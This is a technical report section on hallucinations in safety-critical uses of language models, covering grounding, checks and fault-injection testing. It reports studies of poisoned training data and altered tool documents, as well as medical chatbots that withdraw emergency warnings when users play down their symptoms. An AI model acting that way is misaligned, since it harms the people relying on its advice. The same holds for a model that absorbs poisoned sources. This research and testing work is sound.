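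A simulator places every object in a scene, so it can supply exact labels at little cost per image. But simulated images differ from real camera images, and a detector trained on them may fail on the road. The National Academies call this sim-to-real shift. Simulated data can also reintroduce the shortcut problem. If every child in the training data comes from a simulator and every adult from a camera, the detector may learn to tell children from adults by the simulator's rendering style.

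Image-generating models can produce more natural scenes, and the National Academies expect them to contribute training data. But these models can also hallucinate. If a developer requests a cyclist at dusk and the model draws only a bicycle, the automatic label "cyclist" is false, and a detector trained on many such images may report riders who aren't there. Similarly, a language model that writes training questions and answers can pass its own false part numbers to the next model.

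Synthetic events also change how often a danger appears in the training data. If half of a detector's night-time training images contain pedestrians, it may become too likely to report one on an empty road. For these reasons, people should check a sample of the synthetic labels. The test set should also consist of real data wherever possible, because a test on simulated children measures how well the detector recognises simulated children rather than real ones.

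### Why clean text still leads to false answers

A language model would hallucinate even if every sentence in its training data were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

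The argument concerns base models, which have learned from a large body of text but haven't yet been trained further to be helpful. This initial training teaches the model to match the distribution of that text. To produce only valid statements, the model would have to distinguish them from invalid ones, at least implicitly. Kalai and colleagues prove that its rate of false outputs is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in a test where half are valid and half are random errors.

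For some facts, no model can pass that test. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can judge a word it has rarely seen, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. If the training text never gives the date, the model can do no better than guess one of 365 days. It has also learned that people who write about birthdays usually give a date, so it is more likely to continue with a date than with "I don't know".

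Facts that appear only once show how common this situation is. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the birds in a naturalist's notebook appear there a single time, the naturalist has probably not yet seen many of the species in the area. Likewise, the share of training examples whose fact appears once estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

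error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

Here, N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. w is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. d measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model gives answers it rates above a certain probability with how often those answers occur in the training text. Ordinary training keeps d small, because a model with a large d could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

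If 20% of 100 million birthday statements concern a person mentioned only once, and d is zero, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With one million statements, this minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it is negative and so gives no information. The bound is therefore useful for very large bodies of text but not for a plant's own few thousand records. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not allow for questions or for the answer "I don't know".

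Many facts about a plant are of this kind. For example, the pressure limit of a custom-built valve may appear in only one datasheet, which the model may never have seen.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks work against this goal. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Vempala (2025) says that the further training also destroys the base model's calibration.

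Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the instructions of each test. If the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining scores zero. A model that is 80% confident would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should decline. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm in a general benchmark, since the harm depends on the application. The operator of a single chemical plant doesn't have this difficulty, because its hazard list already shows which errors are worst.

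### Objections to the argument

*Innovation* (2026) objects that the original framework of Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the source documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it were true, and an error in Wikipedia would count as a fact. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that mistakes in real data should only raise the error rate.

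The bound also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, which isn't true of many engineering facts. For example, valve ratings come in standard classes, so a model may infer a limit that wasn't in its training data. It may also infer the wrong limit, and a wrong limit from the standard list will look plausible to a technician.

The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound doesn't apply to this program because it doesn't reproduce the distribution of its training text. The formula therefore explains where the errors originate, but an assessor can't use it to predict how many a particular chatbot will make.

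Kalai and colleagues base their argument about scoring on incentives and a survey of ten benchmarks. They argue persuasively about what developers have reason to optimise, but they don't report an experiment in which changing the scoring made deployed models hallucinate less.

### Adding facts and keeping out falsehoods

Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, can teach a model facts it lacks about a plant, but it can also make the model hallucinate more. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 with question-and-answer pairs, some of which contained facts new to the model. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and it hallucinated more as it learned them. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as an initial fall in hallucinations followed by a rise. One explanation is that examples containing new facts train a model to assert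 things it has no basis for. Stopping the training early limits the harm, but the model then doesn't learn many of the new facts. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, so a team that fine-tunes one should measure the effect on questions outside its new examples.

Small amounts of false text can also make a model less safe. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a training set with medical misinformation. These models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, yet they did as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on the original data. The models were small by today's standards, and later training can remove some falsehoods learned from the data, such as common misconceptions.

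A random audit would almost certainly miss contamination at that level. If one passage in 100,000 is false, an auditor who reads 1,000 passages has about a 1% chance of finding a false one. Accepting text only from named publishers and issuers offers better protection, because the team doesn't have to find each false passage by reading.

### When the buyer cannot see the data

Most of these checks require access to the training data, which a company renting a general-purpose model doesn't have. Carmakers could once demand records for a learned component from data collection to final testing. Feakins and colleagues explain that this traceability is lost when a supplier trains a model on web-scale text for no particular use. The buyer can't audit the labels, count the rare cases or find out whether the model was trained on a superseded manual.

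Buyers have more freedom to retrain a model if they can download its weights, but they usually can't see the original training data. Retraining also has its own risks. Feakins and colleagues cite 2023 work by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data could have unintended consequences.

A buyer can still test the model from outside. It can ask the supplier when the training data end and request notice of every update. It can also write private test questions, since the supplier may have trained on public ones. Some questions should cover recently changed limits, and others should name parts that don't exist, to see whether the model invents specifications for them.

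Such a test can expose a bad model, but it can't show that a good one meets a strict limit. Suppose the chemical plant tests the model with 500 questions about isolation steps and finds no dangerous answers. At the usual 95% confidence, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.6%. If technicians ask 1,000 such questions a year, that would allow up to six dangerous answers a year, while the managers' limit is 0.01. However, the plant controls its own datasheets and procedures. Once engineers have checked these for the test, they can also supply them to the model when a technician asks a question, without retraining it.

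## Tying answers to approved documents and rules

Grounding means making a language model answer from supplied documents, records or rules instead of from memory alone. The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives both to the model. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare RAG to an open-book exam.

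RAG is easier to keep current than fine-tuning because engineers can change an answer by replacing a datasheet, but it isn't clearly more accurate. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* reports that a model's average hallucination score fell from 2.3 to 1.3 with fine-tuning, to 1.4 with RAG, and to 1.2 with both. The differences among the three approaches were not significant.

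### From document to answer

The software first splits the documents into passages. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant on a Bosch production line that uses passages of 500 characters, each overlapping the next by 100. Such short passages can lose their context. If a datasheet has the valve's number at the top of the page and its pressure at the bottom, the passage with the pressure may not contain the number.

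The collection may also include superseded documents. Fraunhofer IKS's *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability* warns that large databases can mix vetted knowledge with outdated or incomplete information. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) had to correct its reference pages for four of five test documents, apparently because the publishers had revised them. The researchers now archive the exact files they used. A plant should do the same so that an investigator can later find out which text the model received.

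Next, the software looks for the passages that best match the question. Most systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a search about a leaking pump can return a passage about seal failure. Embeddings are much worse at distinguishing documents that use nearly the same words, such as those for two versions of a product or two valves. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a user asks about a parameter in version 2.0 of a product, but that version doesn't have the parameter. Standard retrieval ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, behind pages for versions that have it. Organising the index by version and searching only the requested version improved simple retrieval by 21 to 47 points.

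Zhang and colleagues' system treats codes differently from descriptions. A language model extracts details such as the symptom, component and error code from the question, and software compares them with stored maintenance records. Descriptions score by similarity, but a component or error code scores 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Experts gave the symptom a weight of 0.40, the component and error code 0.15 each, and the station, process and production line 0.10 each. The software then multiplies the total by

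1 / (1 + 1/m − 1/n)

where m is the number of matching fields and n the number of fields in the record. With six fields, a record that matches on one keeps 55% of its score and a record that matches on three keeps 86%.

In a test with 26 questions, this system ranked the correct document first 25 times, compared with 16 for a conventional system. Without a final step that re-ranks the best candidates, it did so 18 times, so matching codes doesn't explain the gain by itself. A record for the wrong component can still score 0.85 out of 1 before the penalty if everything else matches. For a safety limit, the system should require an exact match on the equipment number instead of treating it as one of six factors.

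The search often doesn't find good evidence. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, a radiologist judged the text retrieved for 104 questions relevant for only 48, by a strict standard that allowed no incorrect or off-topic content. With retrieval, the average accuracy of 25 models rose from 68% to 81% on those 48 questions and from 67% to 75% on all 104, which implies a gain of only about four points on the other 56.

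Earlier conversation can also make the search return the wrong passages. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked a RAG system the same question about drugs after heart bypass surgery 100 times. With no earlier conversation, 5 answers contained a hallucination. After ten earlier questions and answers, 40 did. The earlier topics had influenced the search, which returned, for example, a passage about patients with stents. The experiment used a single question and an automated judge, so 40% is not a general rate. Jung and colleagues recommend searching with the latest question only. That fails for a follow-up such as "and its set pressure?", which doesn't name the valve, so the system should then ask the technician which valve they mean.

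The software adds retrieved passages to the model's prompt, but the model may not use them properly. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) explains that the answer can depend on where a passage sits in a long prompt, and that several copies of one article can look like independent confirmation. Testers can separate these causes by supplying a verified passage directly, replacing it with a plausible false one, or moving it within the prompt. Huang also stresses that an answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. For example, a model may accurately quote a limit from an old manual that has since changed.

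The prompt usually tells the model to cite a source for each statement. Magesh and colleagues call a correct answer "grounded" if its citations support its main claims, "misgrounded" if they don't, and "ungrounded" if it has none. They count misgrounded answers as hallucinations. When asked about the opinions of a fictional judge, one legal tool cited a real case by a different judge. Software that only checks whether a cited document exists would have accepted that citation. That basic check is still worthwhile. According to *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the chatbot fabricated 195 of 2,736 references, and fewer than half were correct in every detail.

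Finally, a checker, often another language model, compares each claim with its source and deletes or rewrites unsupported ones. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* tested four features of a RAG system in every combination and found that checking finished answers mattered more than improving the search. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), rewriting reduced the share of hallucinatory answers by 28.4 percentage points with the model Qwen as judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma.

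Deleting unsupported claims left fewer hallucinations than rewriting them, but it also removed accurate details from the same sentences. In an isolation procedure, a missing step can be as dangerous as an invented one, so the system should withhold the whole procedure if any step fails the check.

### A relief valve with the wrong set pressure

Suppose a technician at the chemical plant is refitting relief valve RV-117 and asks the maintenance assistant for its set pressure, the pressure at which it opens to protect the line. The correct value is 10 bar. The search returns a passage from the datasheet for RV-171, a valve of the same model that opens at 16 bar. The page heading with the valve's number ended up in a different passage, so the model receives only "Set pressure: 16 bar". It answers that RV-117 opens at 16 bar and cites the datasheet.

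The claim checker finds 16 bar in both the answer and the passage, so it accepts the answer. If the technician sets the valve to 16 bar, the pressure in the line can rise far above its limit before the valve opens.

The plant also has a fixed software check, which uses neither a language model nor the retrieved passage. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the valve number, RV-117, from the technician's question.
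2. It reads the quantity, value and unit from the assistant's answer: set pressure, 16, bar.
3. It looks up RV-117 in the equipment register, the plant's database of installed equipment, and finds 10 bar.
4. Because the two values differ, it blocks the answer and shows the technician the register's value with a warning that the sources conflict.

The check has to take the valve number from the question. If it took the number from the cited datasheet, it would look up RV-171 and confirm 16 bar. Jung and colleagues similarly recommend comparing drug doses against an authoritative medical database.

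This check fails if the technician mistypes the number or if nobody updated the register after a valve change. It also fails if the code can't read the model's answer, such as "sixteen bar", so the code should block any answer like that. Without safeguards, the assistant gives four dangerous answers a year about pressure limits, and the managers tolerate 0.02 a year. If retrieval cuts the four to one, the check must catch at least 98% of the remaining dangerous answers. Missing even 3% would leave 0.03 a year, which is over the limit.

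When the register already holds the value, a simpler design is to have software insert it into the answer, so that the model never writes the number.

### Rules, reasoning and retrieved examples

Some answers depend on a rule as well as a recorded fact. Under ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related machine controls, engineers give each safety function a required performance level from a to e, with e for the most dangerous hazards. They start at level a and go up two levels if the injury would be serious, one more if people are frequently exposed, and one more if people could hardly avoid the harm.

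In a 2025 experiment, six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, assigned these levels to 100 hazards described in the standard's own terms and 100 that a safety engineer had described in everyday language. The models worked with six kinds of prompt:

- the description alone
- the description and the standard's rules
- the description and instructions to reason step by step
- the description, the rules and the reasoning instructions
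- the description, the rules and similar solved cases retrieved from a database
- all of these together

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on the standard wording with the rules alone. With step-by-step reasoning and no rules, accuracy ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5 mini. The models also identified every level e case when given the rules, while some missed some of these most dangerous cases without them. The rules were also the most reliable choice on the engineer's wording, where several models scored only 55% to 60% from the description alone.

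Retrieved cases had mixed effects. On the engineer's wording, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini scored above 95% with rules and retrieved cases, but DeepSeek Reasoner fell to about 72% and its recall for level e dipped. Across the six models, adding step-by-step reasoning to the rules and retrieved cases made 19 correct ratings wrong and corrected 11 others.

The usual cause was a phrase in a retrieved case. If that case described harm as "scarcely possible" to avoid, the model tended to apply the phrase to the new case. This led three models to raise the rating for a hazard involving splashes of liquid metal from d to e. These errors were on the safe side, but reusing phrases could presumably lower a rating if the retrieved cases were milder than the new one.

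Responses also took two to ten times as long with reasoning prompts. Given retrieved cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash took about 78 seconds per hazard when prompted to reason step by step and about 4 seconds otherwise.

The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because the standard wording nearly states the three inputs and the answer key came from the same rules. A few lines of ordinary code can compute the level from those inputs without error. A language model is useful for extracting the inputs from an engineer's description, and an expert can confirm them before the code runs.

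### How often grounded systems still err

Vendors of legal research software claimed early on that RAG had solved hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools in spring 2024 and scored the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%.

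Those rates make Ask Practical Law AI look better than it was. It gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions and accurate answers to only about 20%, so nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations. A buyer should ask for the error rate among complete answers as well as the rate across all questions.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so readers had no source for checking the claims most likely to be wrong. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to overruled cases but kept the claims based on them.

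More recent measurements come mostly from medicine. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* compared a model's reviews of 213 prescriptions with and without information from the drugs' package inserts. Adding this information reduced the share of reviews containing a hallucination from 19.7% to 4.7%. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned interactions between drugs, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs. A maintenance assistant may have similar trouble when an answer depends on several datasheets.

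*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports that the hallucination rate on questions about a German surgical guideline fell from 42% to 4% with retrieval, as scored by an automated judge. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a chatbot that answered patients' questions before they consented to treatment hallucinated in 5 of 52 answers with retrieval and 15 of 39 without. In four of the five cases with retrieval, the supplied documents did not contain the answer. A system that declines to answer when it finds no relevant passage could have avoided most of these five hallucinations.

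Retrieval can also make a model worse. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a study by Rewthamrongsris and colleagues on antibiotics to prevent heart infections, in which retrieval lowered the accuracy of two of three models and left the third about the same.

Zhang and colleagues' results are the closest to the maintenance-assistant example. Over eight months, the Bosch system gave 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the unflagged answers, so the true error rate is probably higher. In the earlier controlled test, experts gave the system's answers 84.1% of the available points, even though it almost always ranked the correct document first.

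In the three medical comparisons, supplying documents reduced hallucinations roughly four- to tenfold. The chemical plant has to cut dangerous answers about pressure limits 200-fold and dangerous answers overall 100-fold, so retrieval alone is unlikely to be enough. None of these studies measured how many of the remaining errors could have injured someone in a plant.

### Restricting output to verified structures

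Free text is hard to check automatically, so some developers make the model fill in a fixed structure instead. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to look for dangerous logic in vehicle software before it runs.

A language model first lists the signals that a piece of code uses, choosing from candidates retrieved from the carmaker's catalogues. A fixed program checks that each signal exists and has a permitted format and value. The model then writes an event chain, an ordered diagram of what the code does, such as "camera senses, pedestrian detected, brake". A second program checks the order against safety rules, for example that braking must follow detection and acceleration must not follow it.

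Petrovic and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 ten times on each task. The three event-chain tasks each contained a deliberate fault, such as a car that accelerates when it detects a pedestrian.

| Task | GPT-5 successes | Llama 3.3 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Identify low-level vehicle messages, 20 candidates | 90% | 80% |
| Identify low-level vehicle messages, 50 candidates | 90% | 70% |
| Identify standardised vehicle signals, 20 candidates | 100% | 100% |
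| Identify standardised vehicle signals, 50 candidates | 90% | 90% |
| Build an event chain that reveals the fault | 90%, 90%, 100% | 70%, 80%, 80% |

Ten runs are too few to distinguish 90% from 100%, and Petrovic and colleagues did not test the retrieval step that supplies the candidates. The failures still point to a weakness in the design. The first program can reject an invented signal, but it accepts a real signal that is unrelated to the code. The second program checks the model's diagram rather than the code, so it misses the error if the diagram shows the correct order but the code does something else.

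Petrovic and colleagues' catalogue check protects against invented content, and the ready-made entries in Tetteh and colleagues' STPA tool protect against omissions. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes helping human reviewers by attaching the source, assumptions, check results and review status to every statement a model drafts about a medical device. When a source document changes, engineers could find the statements that depend on it. The paper outlines how to evaluate the framework but reports no results yet.

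For isolation steps, the chemical plant can use the strictest structure, in which the model only chooses the approved procedure that fits the question and the software displays it word for word. This keeps the model from dropping a step, but the model can still choose the procedure for the wrong pump. The software can check the pump's number against the register in the same way as the valve's.

### What grounding costs

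Most of the money goes to preparing documents. In an invented example, an engineer at $80 an hour spends 15 minutes on each of a plant's 3,000 documents, confirming its revision and linking it to the right equipment. The work takes 750 hours and costs $60,000. The collection then needs upkeep. At Bosch, the plant's IT staff decide what to add using a dashboard that shows which stations have no processed records and which questions matched nothing.

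Lengthening the inputs costs far less. Five passages of 1,000 characters each add roughly 1,250 tokens to a question, or 12.5 million tokens over 10,000 questions a year. At August 2025 prices, those tokens would have cost about $3 with GPT-5 mini and $190 with Claude Opus 4.1. Accuracy is the stronger reason to keep inputs short, since a model can miss the one passage that matters among many.

Searching takes time, and each check by a language model adds more. A technician can usually wait, but the delay is often too long for a moving vehicle. A register lookup adds almost no delay. Zhang and colleagues sped up their system by reusing the stored analysis of an earlier question when a new one is very similar. A plant that does the same should treat two questions as similar only if they name the same equipment. Otherwise, the system could answer a question about RV-117 using the analysis of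 one about RV-171.

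## Testing in simulation with deliberate errors

The register check in the RV-117 example may have to block only one dangerous answer a year, so the chemical plant could rely on it for years without learning whether it works. The plant's engineers can find out sooner by feeding the check false answers. This is called fault injection, which means deliberately inserting errors into a system to see how it responds. Engineers have long used it to test processors, memory and other hardware. In a simulator, they can also insert errors that would be too dangerous to introduce on a public road or in a running plant.

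### Designing the experiment

Testers take their scenarios from the hazard list, starting with the hazards with the lowest limits. Accident records can help them choose the setting. Nascimento and colleagues chose a road junction partly because of US crash reports from 2021 to 2025 involving automated driving and driver assistance. After they excluded vehicles that were stopped, parked or reversing, 420 reports with an alleged injury remained. Of those crashes, 146 happened at junctions, more than on any other type of road.

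Testers first run each scenario many times without inserted errors to get a baseline, because even a system that is working normally sometimes fails. They then repeat the runs with errors. In a car, they usually insert these between perception and control. For the maintenance assistant, testers would change "10 bar" to "16 bar" after the model writes its answer and before the register check reads it.

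The errors should vary in type, frequency and duration. A permanent error lasts until someone fixes its cause, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a transient one happens once and disappears. A car may recover from a phantom obstacle that lasts a fraction of a second but not from one that stays in its path.

Finally, the testers measure harm, such as collisions or plant shutdowns, as well as wrong outputs. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models answering orthodontic questions, found that hallucinations overall were seven times as common as those with clinical consequences. The models' overall hallucination rates differed by up to 27 percentage points, but their rates of consequential errors differed by only 6, too little to tell any two models apart.

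A careful experiment also includes runs with the injection software switched on but inserting no errors, to check whether the software itself disturbs the system. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* and found no significant disturbance.

### 18,356 crossings of one junction

Nascimento and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on hallucinations in self-driving cars. In each run, a self-driving car starts 250 metres from a junction without traffic lights and has to cross a one-way street. Five cars with the right of way approach from its left at up to 54 km/h. The control software predicts when the junction will be empty and adjusts the car's speed so that it arrives in the middle of the nearest gap it can reach. A run ends when the car crosses, collides, or stops for good because it finds no safe gap.

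The simulator replaces a real perception system by supplying the true positions of the cars, except those out of view, and adding ordinary sensor error. Every run included this sensor error. Nascimento and colleagues made no other changes to the information in 8,695 baseline runs, and altered it just before it reached the control software in the other 9,661. They combined 20 settings of their six error types with five probabilities, from 1% to 50%, and two durations, intermittent and permanent, then ran each of the 200 combinations about 50 times. Intermittent errors had a new chance of occurring in every cycle of the software, roughly 69 times a second. Permanent errors had one chance at the start of the run and, if they occurred, lasted until the end.

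| Error type | What the control software received | Collision odds compared with baseline | Fall in average minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing car missing | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | No cars in a strip 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom object | A car that does not exist | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
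| Late information | Positions 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | Distances to the junction wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (not statistically significant) | 1.52 m |
| All types together | | 3.09 | 1.60 m |

The third column gives odds ratios. The odds of a collision are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds with errors by the odds without them. Nascimento and colleagues report baseline odds of 0.01, but their standard error implies odds closer to 0.013, or about 110 collisions in the 8,695 runs. Multiplying 0.013 by the odds ratio of 3.09 gives odds of 0.040, or a collision in about 3.9% of runs, so the risk roughly tripled. An odds ratio approximates the ratio of the risks only when the event is rare. If half the baseline runs had ended in a collision, the same odds ratio would have raised the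 risk from 50% to 76%.

More frequent errors caused more collisions. At error probabilities of 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline. They were 2.36 times the baseline at 10%, 3.47 times at 25% and 8.53 times at 50%. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision, while a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect.

Permanent errors had an odds ratio of 3.86, compared with 2.34 for intermittent ones. The 3.86 understates how dangerous a permanent error is once it occurs, because the five probabilities average 18%, so about four in five of the "permanent" runs contained no inserted error. If the runs without an error ended in collisions as often as the baseline runs did, about one in five of the runs with an active error ended in a collision.

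### Results to treat with caution

One setting seemed to make the car safer. When the missed or phantom object was the third car in the line, the collision odds fell to 0.24 times the baseline. An error can prevent a collision by luck. For example, if a phantom makes a tight gap look closed, the control software may wait for a wider one or stop, and neither counts as a collision. Nascimento and colleagues did not test this explanation. They attribute the result to the scenario's layout and expect that different starting positions or speeds would change it.

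Chance may also have played a part. The published figures imply about three collisions in nearly 1,000 runs with this setting, compared with the 12 or 13 expected at the baseline rate. Nascimento and colleagues pooled missed and phantom cars and compared 17 settings with the baseline. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 17 would look significant even if none had any effect.

The results for distance are less convincing than those for collisions, which increased with the frequency of errors. The average minimum distance between the self-driving car and the nearest crossing car fell from 8.62 metres to 7.02 metres, but the drop was about the same when errors were rare (1.62 metres at a probability of 1%) as when they were common (1.52 metres at 25%). In the runs with permanent errors, the distance fell by 1.73 metres on average. If the 18% of these runs with an active error had caused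 the whole drop, each would have had to lose about 9.5 metres, which is more than the entire baseline distance. Something else must have differed between the runs with and without error injection. For instance, the injection software might have changed the timing of the control loop, which runs with the software on but inserting no errors would have revealed.

All these numbers come from one junction, one simulator and one simple control program. When Nascimento and colleagues rotated the perceived positions 25° to the right, the collision odds rose to 7.23 times the baseline, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. The traffic came from the left, so a junction with traffic from the right might well reverse the result. A planner that tracked each car over time might ignore an object's brief disappearance. Nascimento and colleagues say that the effect sizes apply to this scenario.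 A carmaker could reuse their method and list of error types but would have to measure the odds for its own vehicle and roads.

### A simulated chemical plant

The equivalent for a language model is a simulated workplace that responds to its output. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated acetone plant with 22 alarms, five pairs of working and spare pumps, and 11 automatic safety functions that the language model cannot override. They introduced 20 combinations of equipment faults, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. Without intervention, 18 of these combinations ended in a shutdown.

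They then let four small language models respond to the faults by sending up to three commands at a time, such as starting a spare pump. They checked each command in one of five ways. The fixed rules checked whether the evidence for the command existed and whether the model had the authority to give it and had followed the plant's procedures. The experiment took 500 runs, and the table shows how many of the 20 scenarios still ended in a shutdown.

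| Check on each command | GPT-5 nano, deciding as often as every five minutes | GPT-5 nano, deciding only at new events | Llama 3.2 3B, deciding only at new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond correct format | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same language model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

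The other two models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had seven or eight shutdowns regardless of the check used. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two shutdowns may be due to chance. In four scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling, no single command they evaluated could have kept the plant within its limits. Testers should identify such cases in advance, since a shutdown may be the right outcome.

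In the run most useful to a safety assessor, GPT-5 nano ordered a lower liquid level in a drum that collects condensed liquid while the drum was leaking. The controller withdrew more liquid, and the plant shut down about 23 minutes into the run. Without the AI, it would have shut down at about 46 minutes. The command was in the correct format and within the permitted range, so the mistake was visible only in its effect on the plant.

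Vyas and Mercangöz also tested the fixed rules by submitting an improper proposal in each of the 20 scenarios. The rules blocked 12, including four proposals to bypass a safety function.

The simulator stopped its clock while the models worked, which makes the slower arrangements look better than they are. One pump failure shuts the plant down 6.9 minutes after it begins. Mistral 7B took an average of 6.75 minutes per decision when it had to wait for the simulated check, so in a real plant its command could easily have come too late.

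### Simulated people, altered documents and faulty tools

A chatbot also needs people to talk to, and other language models can play them. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, tested three medical chatbots in use on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya over more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation. The chatbots often recognised an emergency at first but withdrew the warning when the user played down the symptoms. One agreed with a pregnant user that her vaginal bleeding was "not a problem". A test with single questions would have missed this. The plant's engineers could check for the same weakness by having a simulated technician insist that a leak is too small to matter. (The first two authors work for the company that developed the testing method.)

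Testers can plant errors in a grounded model's source documents to see whether it notices them. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 patient cases, each with a genuine medical guideline and a deliberately altered version that had, for example, a wrong dose or a missing warning. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. In about two-thirds of these errors, they described the two versions as equivalent.

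The models chose correctly 82.3% of the time when the genuine guideline came first but only 36.7% when it came second, so a tester who always put it first would have greatly overestimated their ability. Omar and colleagues report that the models did worst with missing safety warnings, but the counts for their ten types of change add up to about 12,000, more than the number of decisions, so the exact rates are uncertain. The models had to choose one version and could not consult anything else. For RV-117, testers could supply the current datasheet and a superseded one in both orders and allow the assistant to report a conflict.

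Many language models use software tools, such as databases and calculators, that can return false data. Iannillo and colleagues injected tool faults based on 57,240 discussions of problems and changes in public software projects. Some faults were error messages or delays, and others were wrong values in the correct format. Over 1,350 runs with two models, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model withstood the faults no better than the smaller one.

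Most of those faults were explicit error messages, which a model has some chance of noticing. False values are more worrying. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replays a recorded run and alters one tool's response. The best of five systems passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the system confidently used the wrong value. This method makes repairs easy to test, because the developer can repeat exactly the same fault. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) similarly pairs each run containing a wrong value with a clean run of the same task.

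Even two runs with the same fault and the same result may not be equivalent. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may return the correct value in one run but not in the other. If the maintenance assistant receives "16 bar", later reads "10 bar" in the equipment register and still repeats 16, it has failed to resolve a conflict, which it could not have done without receiving the correct value. Testers should therefore record the information the model received as well as its answer.

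The model can also introduce a false value when it queries a tool. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a simulated factory in which a user asked about defects at the bonding station. The model searched the database for "BOND-1", a station that did not exist, and then wrote a fluent analysis. The real bonding station had the most defect reports on the line that week. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers it used. Testers can add invented identifiers like these to the errors they inject.

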